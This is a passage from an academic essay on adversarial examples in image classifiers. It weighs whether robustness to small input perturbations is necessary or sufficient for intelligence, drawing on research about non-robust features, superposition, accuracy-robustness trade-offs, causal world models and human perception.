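Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that non-robust features help a network classify labelled pictures but doubt that this makes them useful in general. A meaningless mark in the corner of every cat photograph would also help the network classify those photographs.

To test this, Li and colleagues built one dataset containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust ones, and trained networks on each in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which use no labels, a network learns to match two altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on ordinary pictures. They used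 the lowest of the four ratios to measure real usefulness. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it was 0.672 and 0.134. Attacks also transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly to networks trained in the other ways.

This is a serious point if intelligence means competence across many tasks, because a pattern that helps with only one task adds little to that competence. But it does not make the pattern unreal. Li and colleagues took their non-robust features from networks trained with labels, and a faint pattern that helps identify cats may reveal very little about what is in a hidden patch of an image.

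The patterns may also be part of the objects they indicate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a network that uses them to classify a cat is responding to the cat's actual appearance, though to less of it than a person would.

Li and colleagues have a stronger case against a companion experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues built a training set containing only the features that a robust network uses. Standard training on this set gave 21.9% robust accuracy, compared with 0% on ordinary photographs, which suggested that fragility comes from the data. Li and colleagues trained networks on such data without labels, used stronger attacks, and found hardly any robustness. The picture-matching method kept 0.23% robust accuracy. Filtering the data is evidently not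 enough to make networks robust, so some of the fragility must come from the networks.

### More features than dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network stores its features. A layer of n neurons outputs n numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction in that space. At most n directions can be perpendicular to one another, but a network can store many more than n features if their directions are only nearly perpendicular. This is called *superposition*, and it works because only a few of the features are present in any one image.

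Gorton and Lewis use a toy network that has to squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. Even if the directions are spread as evenly as possible, they overlap by about 0.2 on average, so a feature at full strength raises or lowers the reading for each of the others by about 0.2. With three other features present, the error in a reading is at most about 0.6 and usually less, and the network can learn to ignore small readings. An attacker can use all 99 other features at once. Moving each by 0.05 in the direction that helps adds

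99 × 0.2 × 0.05 ≈ 1

to the target's reading, as much as if the target were fully present. The ℓ2 length of this perturbation is 0.05 × √99, or about 0.5, half the length of a change that adds the target itself. Many small, coordinated changes add up here just as they do in a weighted sum of pixels.

In the toy networks, more superposition generally went with more fragility, and adversarial training reduced both. The evidence from a real network, ResNet18, is less direct. Gorton and Lewis used a second network to estimate which features were active in ResNet18, and found about 126 active features in the last stage for a clean image and 351 for an attacked one. They had no way to change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they couldn't test whether it causes the fragility there.

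Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism more closely. In small networks, they calculated the best attack from the overlaps between features, then ran an ordinary attack search. The two attacks pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical and random attacks score about 0. When separately trained networks arranged their features more alike, the share of attacks that worked on both rose from 5% to 98%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network fragile but isn't the only possible cause.

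This account may be compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer to pack into the same space. The set-up made this likely, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones and a small perturbation could overwhelm only the weak ones. Elimadi says the weak features correspond only approximately to non-robust features in real images.

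If superposition is a main cause of fragility, the argument from understanding is somewhat weaker. A network could have learned good features and still make mistakes under attack because it stores those features so close together. Gorton and Lewis add that a network would have to give up capacity to become robust, and call this trade-off unavoidable. That seems right for a network of fixed size. But a larger network can keep the same features further apart, so although superposition explains why a network with limited space might be better off fragile, it doesn't show that an intelligent system has to be.

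### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input consists of d + 1 numbers and belongs to class +1 or −1. The first number equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other d numbers are each drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of η times the class and a standard deviation of 1.

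With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak number gives the right class 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its expected value lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses this average easily beats one that uses the reliable first number.

An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.06 can move the weak numbers towards the wrong class, shifting their average from 0.03 to −0.03. This reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy from 99.87% to 0.13%. The same attack can't flip the sign of the first number, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that number scores 95% with or without the attack.

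Could a cleverer classifier combine the two? Consider an attacked input of class +1. In 95% of cases its first number says +1 while its weak numbers look exactly like those of class −1. An ordinary input of class −1 looks the same when its first number happens to be wrong, which is the case 5% of the time. A classifier with 99% accuracy can afford to answer "+1" on at most a fifth of these ordinary inputs, since a fifth of 5% is 1%. It cannot tell the attacked inputs apart from them, so it answers "+1" on at most a fifth of those too, and 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. Tsipras and colleagues prove the general bound:

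robust accuracy ≤ 19 × (1 − standard accuracy).

On this task, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76%. More data would not raise these limits, because they come from the task itself.

The fragile averaging classifier gets more answers right overall than the robust one if an attacker alters fewer than about 4.9% of the inputs. Similarly, a fragile agent can outscore a robust one when hostile environments are rare. The averaging classifier is fragile because it uses all the evidence. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that networks may beat people on some benchmarks for a similar reason, because they use brittle patterns that people ignore.

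In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues reply that real image datasets differ from this task. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one of a different class.

| Image collection | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
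| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two rows exclude a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. In every row, the distance is more than twice the budget.

Yang and colleagues prove that if any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate even when an attacker moves each image by less than r. A cat picture altered this way is less than r from a cat and more than r from every image of another class, so a rule that picks the class with the nearest member is always right. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on an attacker's changes.

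However, the rule requires knowing every possible cat picture, and a learner has only a sample. The distances in the table also depend little on which pictures show cats. Two photographs count as 0.212 apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by that much, which is true of almost any two different photographs. If someone had assigned the labels by tossing a coin, the distances would be much the same, apart from near-duplicates. The proof would still show that a perfect robust classifier exists, but nobody could learn it from examples.

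Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training falls short of what their proof allows. On CIFAR-10, their most robust network scored 84.7% on clean test images and 52.3% on attacked ones, while a standard network scored 93.8% and 0%. The robust network's accuracy under attack was 26 points higher on its training images than on new ones, so its robustness came partly from memorising the training images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning, and stresses how much robustness depends on the amount of training data.

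The two results are compatible because they assume different things about the evidence that survives an attack. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, that evidence points to the wrong class 5% of the time, and a classifier can correct those errors only by using the weak numbers. Yang and colleagues assume that the classes are always too far apart for an attack to confuse them, so the surviving evidence is always enough to identify the right class. The size of the attack also matters. If the attacker in the toy task can change each number by only 0.01, the averaging classifier still gets 97.7% right, which is better than using the reliable number alone.

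For photographs of cats and ships, the evidence that survives an attack is probably enough to settle nearly every case, since people can still name what an attacked picture shows. The conflict between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy on attacked ones would there come from limited data, computing power and network size. The conflict could be permanent in tasks where the robust evidence is incomplete, such as early diagnosis from faint signs. In those tasks, even an ideal reasoner would have to choose between the two kinds of accuracy.

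### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even if the fragile patterns predict the correct label, a critic can object that a network which recognises cats by a faint texture gives the right answer for the wrong reason, and that this is not understanding.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* argues that researchers have been too quick to sort fragile patterns into real signals and noise. Some could be *artefacts*, regular traces that an instrument leaves in what it records, such as the flare a camera lens adds to a picture of the sun. Another artefact appears when we add up smooth waves to reproduce a sudden jump from 0 to 1. The total overshoots to about 1.09 beside the jump, and adding more waves brings the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. Anyone who doesn't know this will get the height of the signal wrong, but with that knowledge they could use the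 overshoot to find where the jump is.

Other fragile patterns may be real features of the world that people cannot perceive. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor, one more than most people, and see contrasts in plumage that looks plain to us. So we can't dismiss a pattern merely because it means nothing to people.

This is a good reason for scientists to study fragile patterns before discarding them, but it only partly answers the critic. Scientists can trust an artefact once they know where it comes from, but a classifier that responds to the artefact doesn't know this. Still, the critic may be asking too much of perception. People locate a sound partly by differences of less than a thousandth of a second between its arrival at the two ears. Few people know this, and headphones can be used to fool them, but we don't conclude that they lack the concept of "left". People can rely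 on a cue they can't explain and still have the concept, provided they also use the concept for other things, but a network that only sorts pictures may have no other use for it.

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) agrees with the critic that the reason matters. He asks when the users of a system can know that its answers are correct, and argues that a high success rate is not enough. Someone who reads a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a true belief but doesn't know the time. His machine example is a system that detects Covid in chest X-rays. Its positive and negative training images came from different collections, and it had learned to use the amount of space above the patient's shoulders.

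Both cases lack *safety*, which several philosophers require for knowledge. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong or, more exactly, if it is true in every similar situation where the person would hold it. Someone who looked at the stopped clock a minute later would still read 8:14 and be wrong. A healthy patient who sat a little lower might get a Covid diagnosis.

A system can be safe without ignoring everything irrelevant. Vandenburgh gives the example of a program that must report whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant input y, which is either 0 or 1. The program computes z = x + 0.3xy and answers "1" if z is above 0.5. Its answer is always correct, even though y affects z whenever x is 1.

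He also argues that safety does not require adversarial robustness. Human judgement isn't robust against every adversary either. A zoo could paint mules to look like zebras, and a determined liar can deceive most of us. We can still know that the animal in front of us is a zebra, as long as painted mules are not a realistic possibility. But a driver who looks at a real barn in a region full of fake ones doesn't know that it is a barn, even though the driver's eyesight is the same as elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a fragile image classifier can give its users knowledge where attacks are unlikely, or where its owners keep attackers out. The same could be true of a Go program that wins all its usual games, even if a specially trained opponent could beat it.

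The comparison with people is inexact. A painted mule looks like a zebra to any observer at that distance, whereas an adversarially altered image of a panda still looks like a panda, and the network misses evidence that is plainly there. The painted mule example doesn't show whether people make that second kind of mistake. Vandenburgh notes that mistaking a façade for a barn would also seem strange to someone who paid attention to what it is made of. But his main point doesn't need the comparison, because it rests on which situations are likely to arise.

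Safety therefore depends on whether a pattern still works when conditions change, even without an attacker. A cat's whiskers pass this test if they still indicate a cat with a different camera or in a different room, while the space above a patient's shoulders fails. Mouton and colleagues tested roughly this by blurring their medical images, adding noise and changing the contrast. On the tissue samples, the standard network's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 24.9%, and the adversarially trained network's fell from 76.1% to 45.8%. The robust network also did better on altered images in three of the other four collections, all except the pneumonia images, though training on altered images might have narrowed the gap. For the tissue samples, the fragile patterns helped only while the images resembled those in training, so a doctor with a different microscope could not safely rely on the standard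 network, despite its higher accuracy on the original images.

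## The case that robustness is not enough

Robustness does not guarantee intelligence, because a device can resist every attack by ignoring its input. A machine that nobody could mislead would have something that GoogLeNet lacked, but it would not necessarily understand anything.

### Constant answers and narrow skills

A device that answers "panda" to every picture is perfectly insensitive, since an attacker can replace the panda with a gibbon or anything else without changing the answer, but it is not intelligent on either notion. Its score on Legg and Hutter's measure would be above zero only because one fixed action happens to earn reward in some environments. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) discusses such a constant classifier and concludes that researchers have to control invariance as well as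 accuracy and sensitivity.

Requiring correct answers too, as robust accuracy does, is still not enough, because a device that can read digits but can't add them up or do anything else can meet that requirement. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a reader of handwritten digits with a filter in front of it that turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. If all the pixels in a scan were already pure black or white, no attack with an ℓ∞ budget below 0.5 could change what the reader receives, so its robust accuracy would equal its ordinary accuracy. Real scans have some grey at the edges of the strokes, but *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that Binary-ABS, a digit reader of this type, still had 60% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4.

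A defender of the sufficiency claim may reply that only robustness at hard tasks counts, such as human-level object recognition. Nobody has built a system that robustly recognizes objects in photographs at human level. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared people with four leading robust networks. The best of the four correctly names 79.7% of ImageNet photographs, and 62.3% under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. So this version of the claim has no direct counterexample yet. Still, a standard network scores about 0% under such attacks, and raising that to 62.3% has produced a system that only chooses among 1,000 labels.

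The defender could instead demand robust accuracy on a large and varied set of tasks. Any system that met this demand would be intelligent in the everyday sense. But robust accuracy is never higher than ordinary accuracy, so the system would also be competent at all those tasks on ordinary inputs, and that competence alone would be enough to make it intelligent. Robustness adds something only if resisting changes to inputs requires an ability that handling ordinary inputs does not.

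### What robustness to every change would prove

The strongest support for the sufficiency claim is a result of this kind that Richens and Everitt prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They describe an environment as a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The values of a variable's direct causes determine the probability of each value it can take. An agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, and its reward depends on the decision and the state of the environment.

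A *local intervention* changes a variable by a rule that ignores all other variables, such as fixing it at one value, adding a constant to it, or turning every yes into a no. A *mixture* picks one of several interventions at random, with set probabilities. The agent's *regret*, δ, is the average reward it loses by not making the best possible decisions.

Now suppose that an agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments, anyone who could observe all of the agent's decisions could work out an approximate causal model from them. The model covers every variable that affects the reward, directly or indirectly. If P is a true probability and P′ the reconstructed one, then

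|P′(value | direct causes) − P(value | direct causes)| ≤ γ(δ),

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. A perfect agent therefore reveals the exact model, including the direction of every arrow. With a less than perfect agent, some weak causal links may be impossible to detect.

The reconstruction looks for the points at which the agent's decision changes. As an invented example, take an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella without looking outside. Carrying it earns 1 point if it rains and costs 1 point if it doesn't, and leaving it at home earns nothing, so the agent should carry it when the chance of rain is above 50%. Suppose someone can make it rain with probability q, which the agent knows, and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, the total chance is

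q + (1 − q)p.

We raise q slowly, and the agent starts to carry the umbrella at q = 37.5%. Then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p is 20%. Next, we force the air pressure low and repeat the test. If the agent now switches at q = 16.7%, the chance of rain under low pressure is 40%, so pressure affects rain. If we instead force only a barometer's needle to "low", a good agent's switching point stays at 37.5%, because the needle doesn't cause rain. An agent that had learned only that low needles and rain go together would switch too early and lose points.

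Richens and Everitt give the more realistic example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The decision must not affect the variables that determine the reward. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather, but a move in chess changes the board, so the proof does not cover chess. Richens and Everitt expect that it could be extended.
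- Some change in the environment must alter the best decision. Otherwise a constant response could be perfect.
- The variables must include every common cause of any two of them, though the agent need not observe them all.
- "Almost all" leaves out finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes how much another varies but not its average.

The agent may know which intervention has taken place. This makes the result stronger, because coping with unknown interventions is harder and so requires at least as much knowledge.

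Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an agent with a good causal model can find good decisions for any other goal that depends on the same variables. They call this a kind of general competence. It brings robustness closer to intelligence, but the competence is limited to the variables in the agent's environment. An agent that passed every test in the umbrella example would have a correct model of rain and air pressure, but might have no other ability. Passing every test in a world as rich as ours would be much stronger evidence of intelligence.

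Resistance to small pixel changes is a much weaker property. Richens and Everitt mention adversarial robustness as one example of a shift, alongside noise and moved objects, but their theorem requires low regret under changes of every size to every variable, including hidden ones. The reconstruction also depends on points where the best decision changes, whereas adversarial training rewards a network for giving the same answer for every change within the budget. In the umbrella example, this is like testing only values of q below 37.5%, where a good agent always leaves the umbrella at home. The test could not distinguish that agent from a device that never carries one.

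### Robust to attacks, fragile in new surroundings

Training a network to resist small changes can even make it worse at handling large ones. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, adversarial training favours the one strong number over the average of the many weak ones. Suppose the strong number records the background of a photograph, such as water behind a ship. If the background is unrelated to the class in a new set of photographs, the robust classifier's accuracy drops from 95% to 50%. The fragile classifier, which never used the background, still scores 99.87%.

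A feature like this background is called *spurious* because it goes with the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on it. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports that networks trained against ℓ2 attacks rely on spurious features whether those features are large or small. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) likewise describes adversarial training as effective against attacks but harmful when conditions change. In its example, a spurious feature matches the class 95% of the time in the training data but doesn't help identify the class in the balanced test data.

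Adversarial training also reduced one network's accuracy on artificially fogged pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%, but it mostly helped with Mouton and colleagues' altered medical images. The outcome depends on whether the features that remain useful under attack also remain useful when conditions change.

### Changes that a network should notice

The digit reader with the black-and-white filter has another fault, excessive invariance. If someone adds the missing strokes of a 4 to a white 1 on a black background, using a grey of 0.49, people will read a 4. But the filter turns the grey strokes black, so the digit reader receives the same image as before and answers "1".

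Ordinary networks can have this fault too. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that can run backwards, from its output to the picture. On ordinary photographs, it was about as accurate as several standard networks. It outputs a long list of numbers, of which only the first 1,000 determine the class. They combined the first 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second photograph, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes.

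Those pictures could differ from the originals by any amount. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues looked for the same fault using changes no larger than robust networks are supposed to withstand, and Tramèr and colleagues extended the work. Both groups used the MNIST digits, which are 28 by 28 pixels.

One program could turn an 8 into a 3, for example. It searched the training images for the digit of another class closest to the 8, after small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then grouped the pixels that differed substantially into clusters and changed only those needed for a convincing 3. Successful altered images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average. A second program moved every pixel towards the target digit by at most ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that kept changes within ε.

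Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of those who labelled it gave it the same new label. Tramèr and colleagues also checked whether various networks gave the new label. The last three columns cover only images in which people saw a new digit.

| Automatic alteration | Success with people | Undefended network agrees | Network trained against ε = 0.3 agrees | Binary-ABS agrees |
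|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 8% |

All five robust networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested did worse than the undefended one in every row. The samples are small, though, and in the 2019 version of the experiment, one robust network did slightly better than the undefended one in the first row, agreeing with people on 58% of the images compared with 54%.

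In the most striking case, a network's designers had proved that at least 87% of its answers on the test digits would stay correct under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. Hand-made alterations within the same limit changed people's labels much more often than the automatic ones did, and 88% of them succeeded, meaning that enough people agreed on a new digit.

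Of the 50 hand-made images, 44 met the 70% standard, and the network matched people's labels on only 12% of the 50. The proof is still valid, since it guarantees only that the network keeps its answer, which in these images had become wrong.

Better training could not have prevented this. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns the image x into a clear example of another class. If ε is larger than ε*(x), a network that keeps its correct answer for x under every change up to ε will misclassify that example. If ε is smaller, the network may still fail under changes larger than ε that leave the digit readable. No single ε rules out both errors, because changes of equal size can differ greatly in meaning.

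Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a measure of size that would solve the problem is as hard as the recognition task itself. Such a measure would put every image of a 3 closer to other 3s than to any other digit, so anyone who had it could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled one.

These experiments also qualify the result of Yang and colleagues, which implies that some classifier can be perfectly robust on MNIST at any perturbation budget below 0.368. When Tramèr and colleagues automatically altered images by at most 0.3, people saw a different digit in about a fifth of them. The distances between images in a dataset don't show how people would label the images that lie between them.

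Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a network can get a high benchmark score while missing such changes because some patterns in the data are *overly robust*. In MNIST, for example, an image with many bright pixels is fairly likely to be an 8. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 can't remove this pattern, but it is presumably a poor guide to 8s in general. In a simplified version of the problem, the correct class depends only on the sign of one number, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second number is always +1 or −1, and its sign matches the class 99% of the time in the cleaned-up training and test data. An attacker with a budget of 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first number but not the second. A classifier that uses only the second number therefore has about 99% robust accuracy, even though it ignores the number that determines the class.

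Smaller budgets do not make this error inevitable, but training with them can still make it more likely. Even networks trained with ε below 0.1 missed more of the real changes than an undefended network did. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

All of this evidence comes from images of digits, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because no other visual task had networks that could withstand such large changes. They do not demonstrate the fault at 4/255, the usual limit on changes to large photographs. But they warn that some researchers train CIFAR-10 networks with changes of up to 32/255, which is enough to blend one class of photograph into another.

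### Robust networks and human categories

Robustness might also lead to intelligence by giving a network human concepts, if resisting attacks forced it to sort the world as people do. Human-like vision is neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence, since an intelligent machine could sort pictures in its own way, and a program that matched every human label might do nothing else. But if robust networks don't share our categories, their robustness is poor evidence that they have our concepts.

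In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested which pictures a network treats as equivalent. They started with random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of the network as a photograph did. They call the result a *model metamer*, after the term for colours that are physically different but look identical. Every picture is a metamer of every other for the device that always answers "panda".

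People then had to say which of 16 kinds of object each metamer showed. When the metamers came from the last layers of standard networks, people did little better than chance, and many of the images looked like noise. Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, though never as easy as photographs. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect.

However, greater robustness did not reliably make metamers more recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues explain that a robust network gives a photograph's label to every picture that people can't tell from that photograph, but may give the same label to many other pictures. Passing the metamer test would not show intelligence either. A program that merely copies its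 input passes perfectly, because no other picture produces the same output as the photograph.

Reznik and colleagues searched for pictures on which robust networks disagree. Their four main networks, ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, had all undergone adversarial training at 4/255. The researchers used an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture, and a search program that repeatedly tried 22 lists and moved towards the better ones. For two networks f and g and two classes A and B, the program minimised

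−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x),

which is close to zero only if f is confident that the picture x shows A and g is confident that it shows B. There were eight classes, including a lion, a race car and a container ship. With six pairs of networks, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three pictures for each combination, this gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 pictures. All of them contained object-like shapes, though some were hard to identify.

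Sixty people each judged 168 pictures, so each picture received ten judgements. They chose between the two classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures.

| Compared with individual people's choices | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Four main networks, pictures built to split them | 48.6% to 51.3% |
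| Majority of the other people, same pictures | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Four main networks, pictures built to split other networks | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further networks, all pictures | 60.7% to 73.2%, average 67.3% |
| One other person, all pictures | 81.3% on average |

In the first row, the average over the four networks had to be 50%, because the two networks behind each picture give opposite answers and every human choice agrees with exactly one of them. A single network could still score far from 50%. In simulations where people's choices followed one network's preferences, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%, which would leave the other three with about 38% on average. In the real experiment, no network stood out. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the four scored between 45.3% and 54.5%. When Reznik and colleagues took confidence into account, they found a weak match with people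 for ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L.

The comparison with people on those pictures is also uneven, because the search targeted the networks and nobody can target a person in the same way. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people might have similar hidden weaknesses. The 17 further networks allow a fairer comparison, since the search targeted neither them nor the participants. These networks still agreed with individual people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another. The gap is presumably smaller on ordinary photographs, because these pictures were chosen to make robust networks disagree.

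Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people. Adversarial training is meant to keep a network's answers stable within small distances of real photographs, and the networks had not failed at this, because the generated pictures could be farther away. The study was also limited to networks built for the same norm and budget, and these differed in too many other ways for the researchers to say why some agreed with people more than others. Because they had only one trained copy of each network, they also could not separate the effects of its design from chance variation in training.

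In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel asked the reverse question, whether networks that more closely resemble human and monkey vision are also more robust. They compared 144 networks on 105 tests covering recordings from the visual cortex, human behaviour, and accuracy on distorted or unusual pictures. Average likeness to the brain recordings explained at most 9.4% of the variation in robust accuracy, and average likeness to human behaviour at most 5.7%. Accuracy on the distorted or unusual pictures explained up to 19.4%. Some individual tests predicted robustness better, especially those measuring how a network responds to texture.

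These figures are for the smallest budget, a quarter of 1/255. At 1/255, none of the three averages explained more than 3%. Hoak and colleagues kept the budgets this low so that the networks' robust accuracies would be spread out instead of falling to zero. Their results are therefore weak evidence about networks that can withstand larger attacks. The 17 further networks of Reznik and colleagues can withstand them, with robust accuracies from 38.8% to 61.4% at 4/255, and again the more robust networks were no closer to people.

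## The case that perception should depend on the direction of change

A perturbation budget treats all changes of the same length alike. Requiring an intelligent agent to be equally stable under all of them assumes that length measures importance, which is often false. Suppose a capital F on white paper is scanned as a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. Adding a black stroke at the bottom, 10 pixels long and 2 thick, turns the F into an E with a change of ℓ2 length 7.7. Dimming the lamp so that the white of the page drops by 0.1 makes a change of nearly 39, but the letter is still an F. A good reader reacts to the stroke and ignores the dimming, although the dimming changes the image five times as much.

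The ℓ∞ norm seems to do better only because the stroke is black. The stroke changes some values by 1, while dimming the lamp changes none by more than 0.1. A pencil stroke that darkens the paper by 0.1 has the same ℓ∞ size as the dimming, and it still makes an E.

Tramèr and colleagues, who made the altered digits that robust networks misread, also replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change of ℓ2 length 19. With random noise of the same length instead, the photograph still showed a goldfinch.

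Researchers can use fixed budgets without believing that the size of a change measures its importance. If no change within the budget alters the right answer, as with the panda, stability in every direction is a reasonable minimum requirement. But much of perception consists of telling changes that matter from equally large ones that don't, which this requirement doesn't cover.

### Sensitivity in different directions

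Let f(x) be the list of a perceiver's responses to an input x, such as the firing rates of neurons or the outputs of one layer of a network. Let J be the matrix of response changes per unit of input change, with a row for each response and a column for each input value. For a small change δ,

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Jδ,

and the squared length of this response is

(Jδ)ᵀ(Jδ) = δᵀJᵀJδ.

The matrix JᵀJ therefore determines how strongly the perceiver responds to a small step in any direction. An ℓ2 budget measures only the step's squared length, δᵀδ. The two measures are proportional only if the perceiver is equally sensitive in every direction.

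Suppose that an input consists of just two numbers, the darkness of a stroke and the brightness of a lamp, and that

JᵀJ = diag(100, 0.01),

which means a matrix with 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the darkness changes by s and the brightness by b, the response has squared length 100s² + 0.01b². Let the perceiver notice a change when the length of the response reaches 1. It then notices a change of 0.1 in the stroke, since 100 × 0.1² = 1, but the lamp has to change by 10, since 0.01 × 10² = 1.

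| Length of step | Response if the stroke changes | Response if the lamp changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 |

No single radius suits both directions. If we require stability only up to a radius of 0.1, a perceiver can pass even if its answer changes whenever the lamp flickers by 0.2. If we raise the radius to 10, the perceiver has to ignore strokes 100 times as dark as the faintest one it can see.

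The same description applies to images, which have many more dimensions. The just-noticeable changes form an ellipse in two dimensions and an ellipsoid in more. Its axes point along the *eigenvectors* of JᵀJ, which are at right angles to one another. A step of length 1 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ produces a response of length √λ, so the threshold in that direction is proportional to 1/√λ. In the example, the eigenvalues differ by a factor of 10,000 and the thresholds by a factor of 100.

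Networks are also more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others, and white-box attacks exploit this. Uneven sensitivity alone is not a valid objection to networks, because any useful perceiver has it.

Real responses are noisy, and a change is detectable only if it stands out from the noise. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) accounts for Gaussian noise with covariance Σ by replacing JᵀJ with JᵀΣ⁻¹J. This is the *Fisher information matrix*, a standard statistical measure of how well an ideal observer could detect small changes. It describes only small changes, and *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) points out that two systems can have the same Fisher information everywhere and still differ greatly in how well they distinguish very different inputs.

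### What people notice

Colour vision provides the most direct measurements, because colours of equal brightness vary in only two dimensions. *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* (Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far a colour had to shift in each direction before people could tell it apart from the original. Eight people each made about 6,000 choices, picking the blob with a different colour out of three. The threshold was the shift at which they were right 66.7% of the time, where guessing gives 33.3%. The thresholds formed ellipses, which were smallest near the grey of the background and grew with distance from it, and their long axes tended to point towards it.

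The statistical model constrains the thresholds to be roughly elliptical, so their shape alone proves little. But Hong and colleagues also measured 25 thresholds per person directly, in separate trials that they didn't use to fit the model. For each person, 22 to 25 of these agreed with the model's predictions within the margin of error.

A measure that matches what people see has to change with the starting colour, because the ellipses differ in size and orientation from one colour to the next. A fixed norm could handle a single ellipse, since we could stretch one axis until the ellipse became a circle and then use ordinary distance, but no single stretch makes all the ellipses circular. *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* (2026) uses a model of neurons in the visual cortex to derive such a measure, and fits four sets of colour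 measurements with the same 17 parameters.

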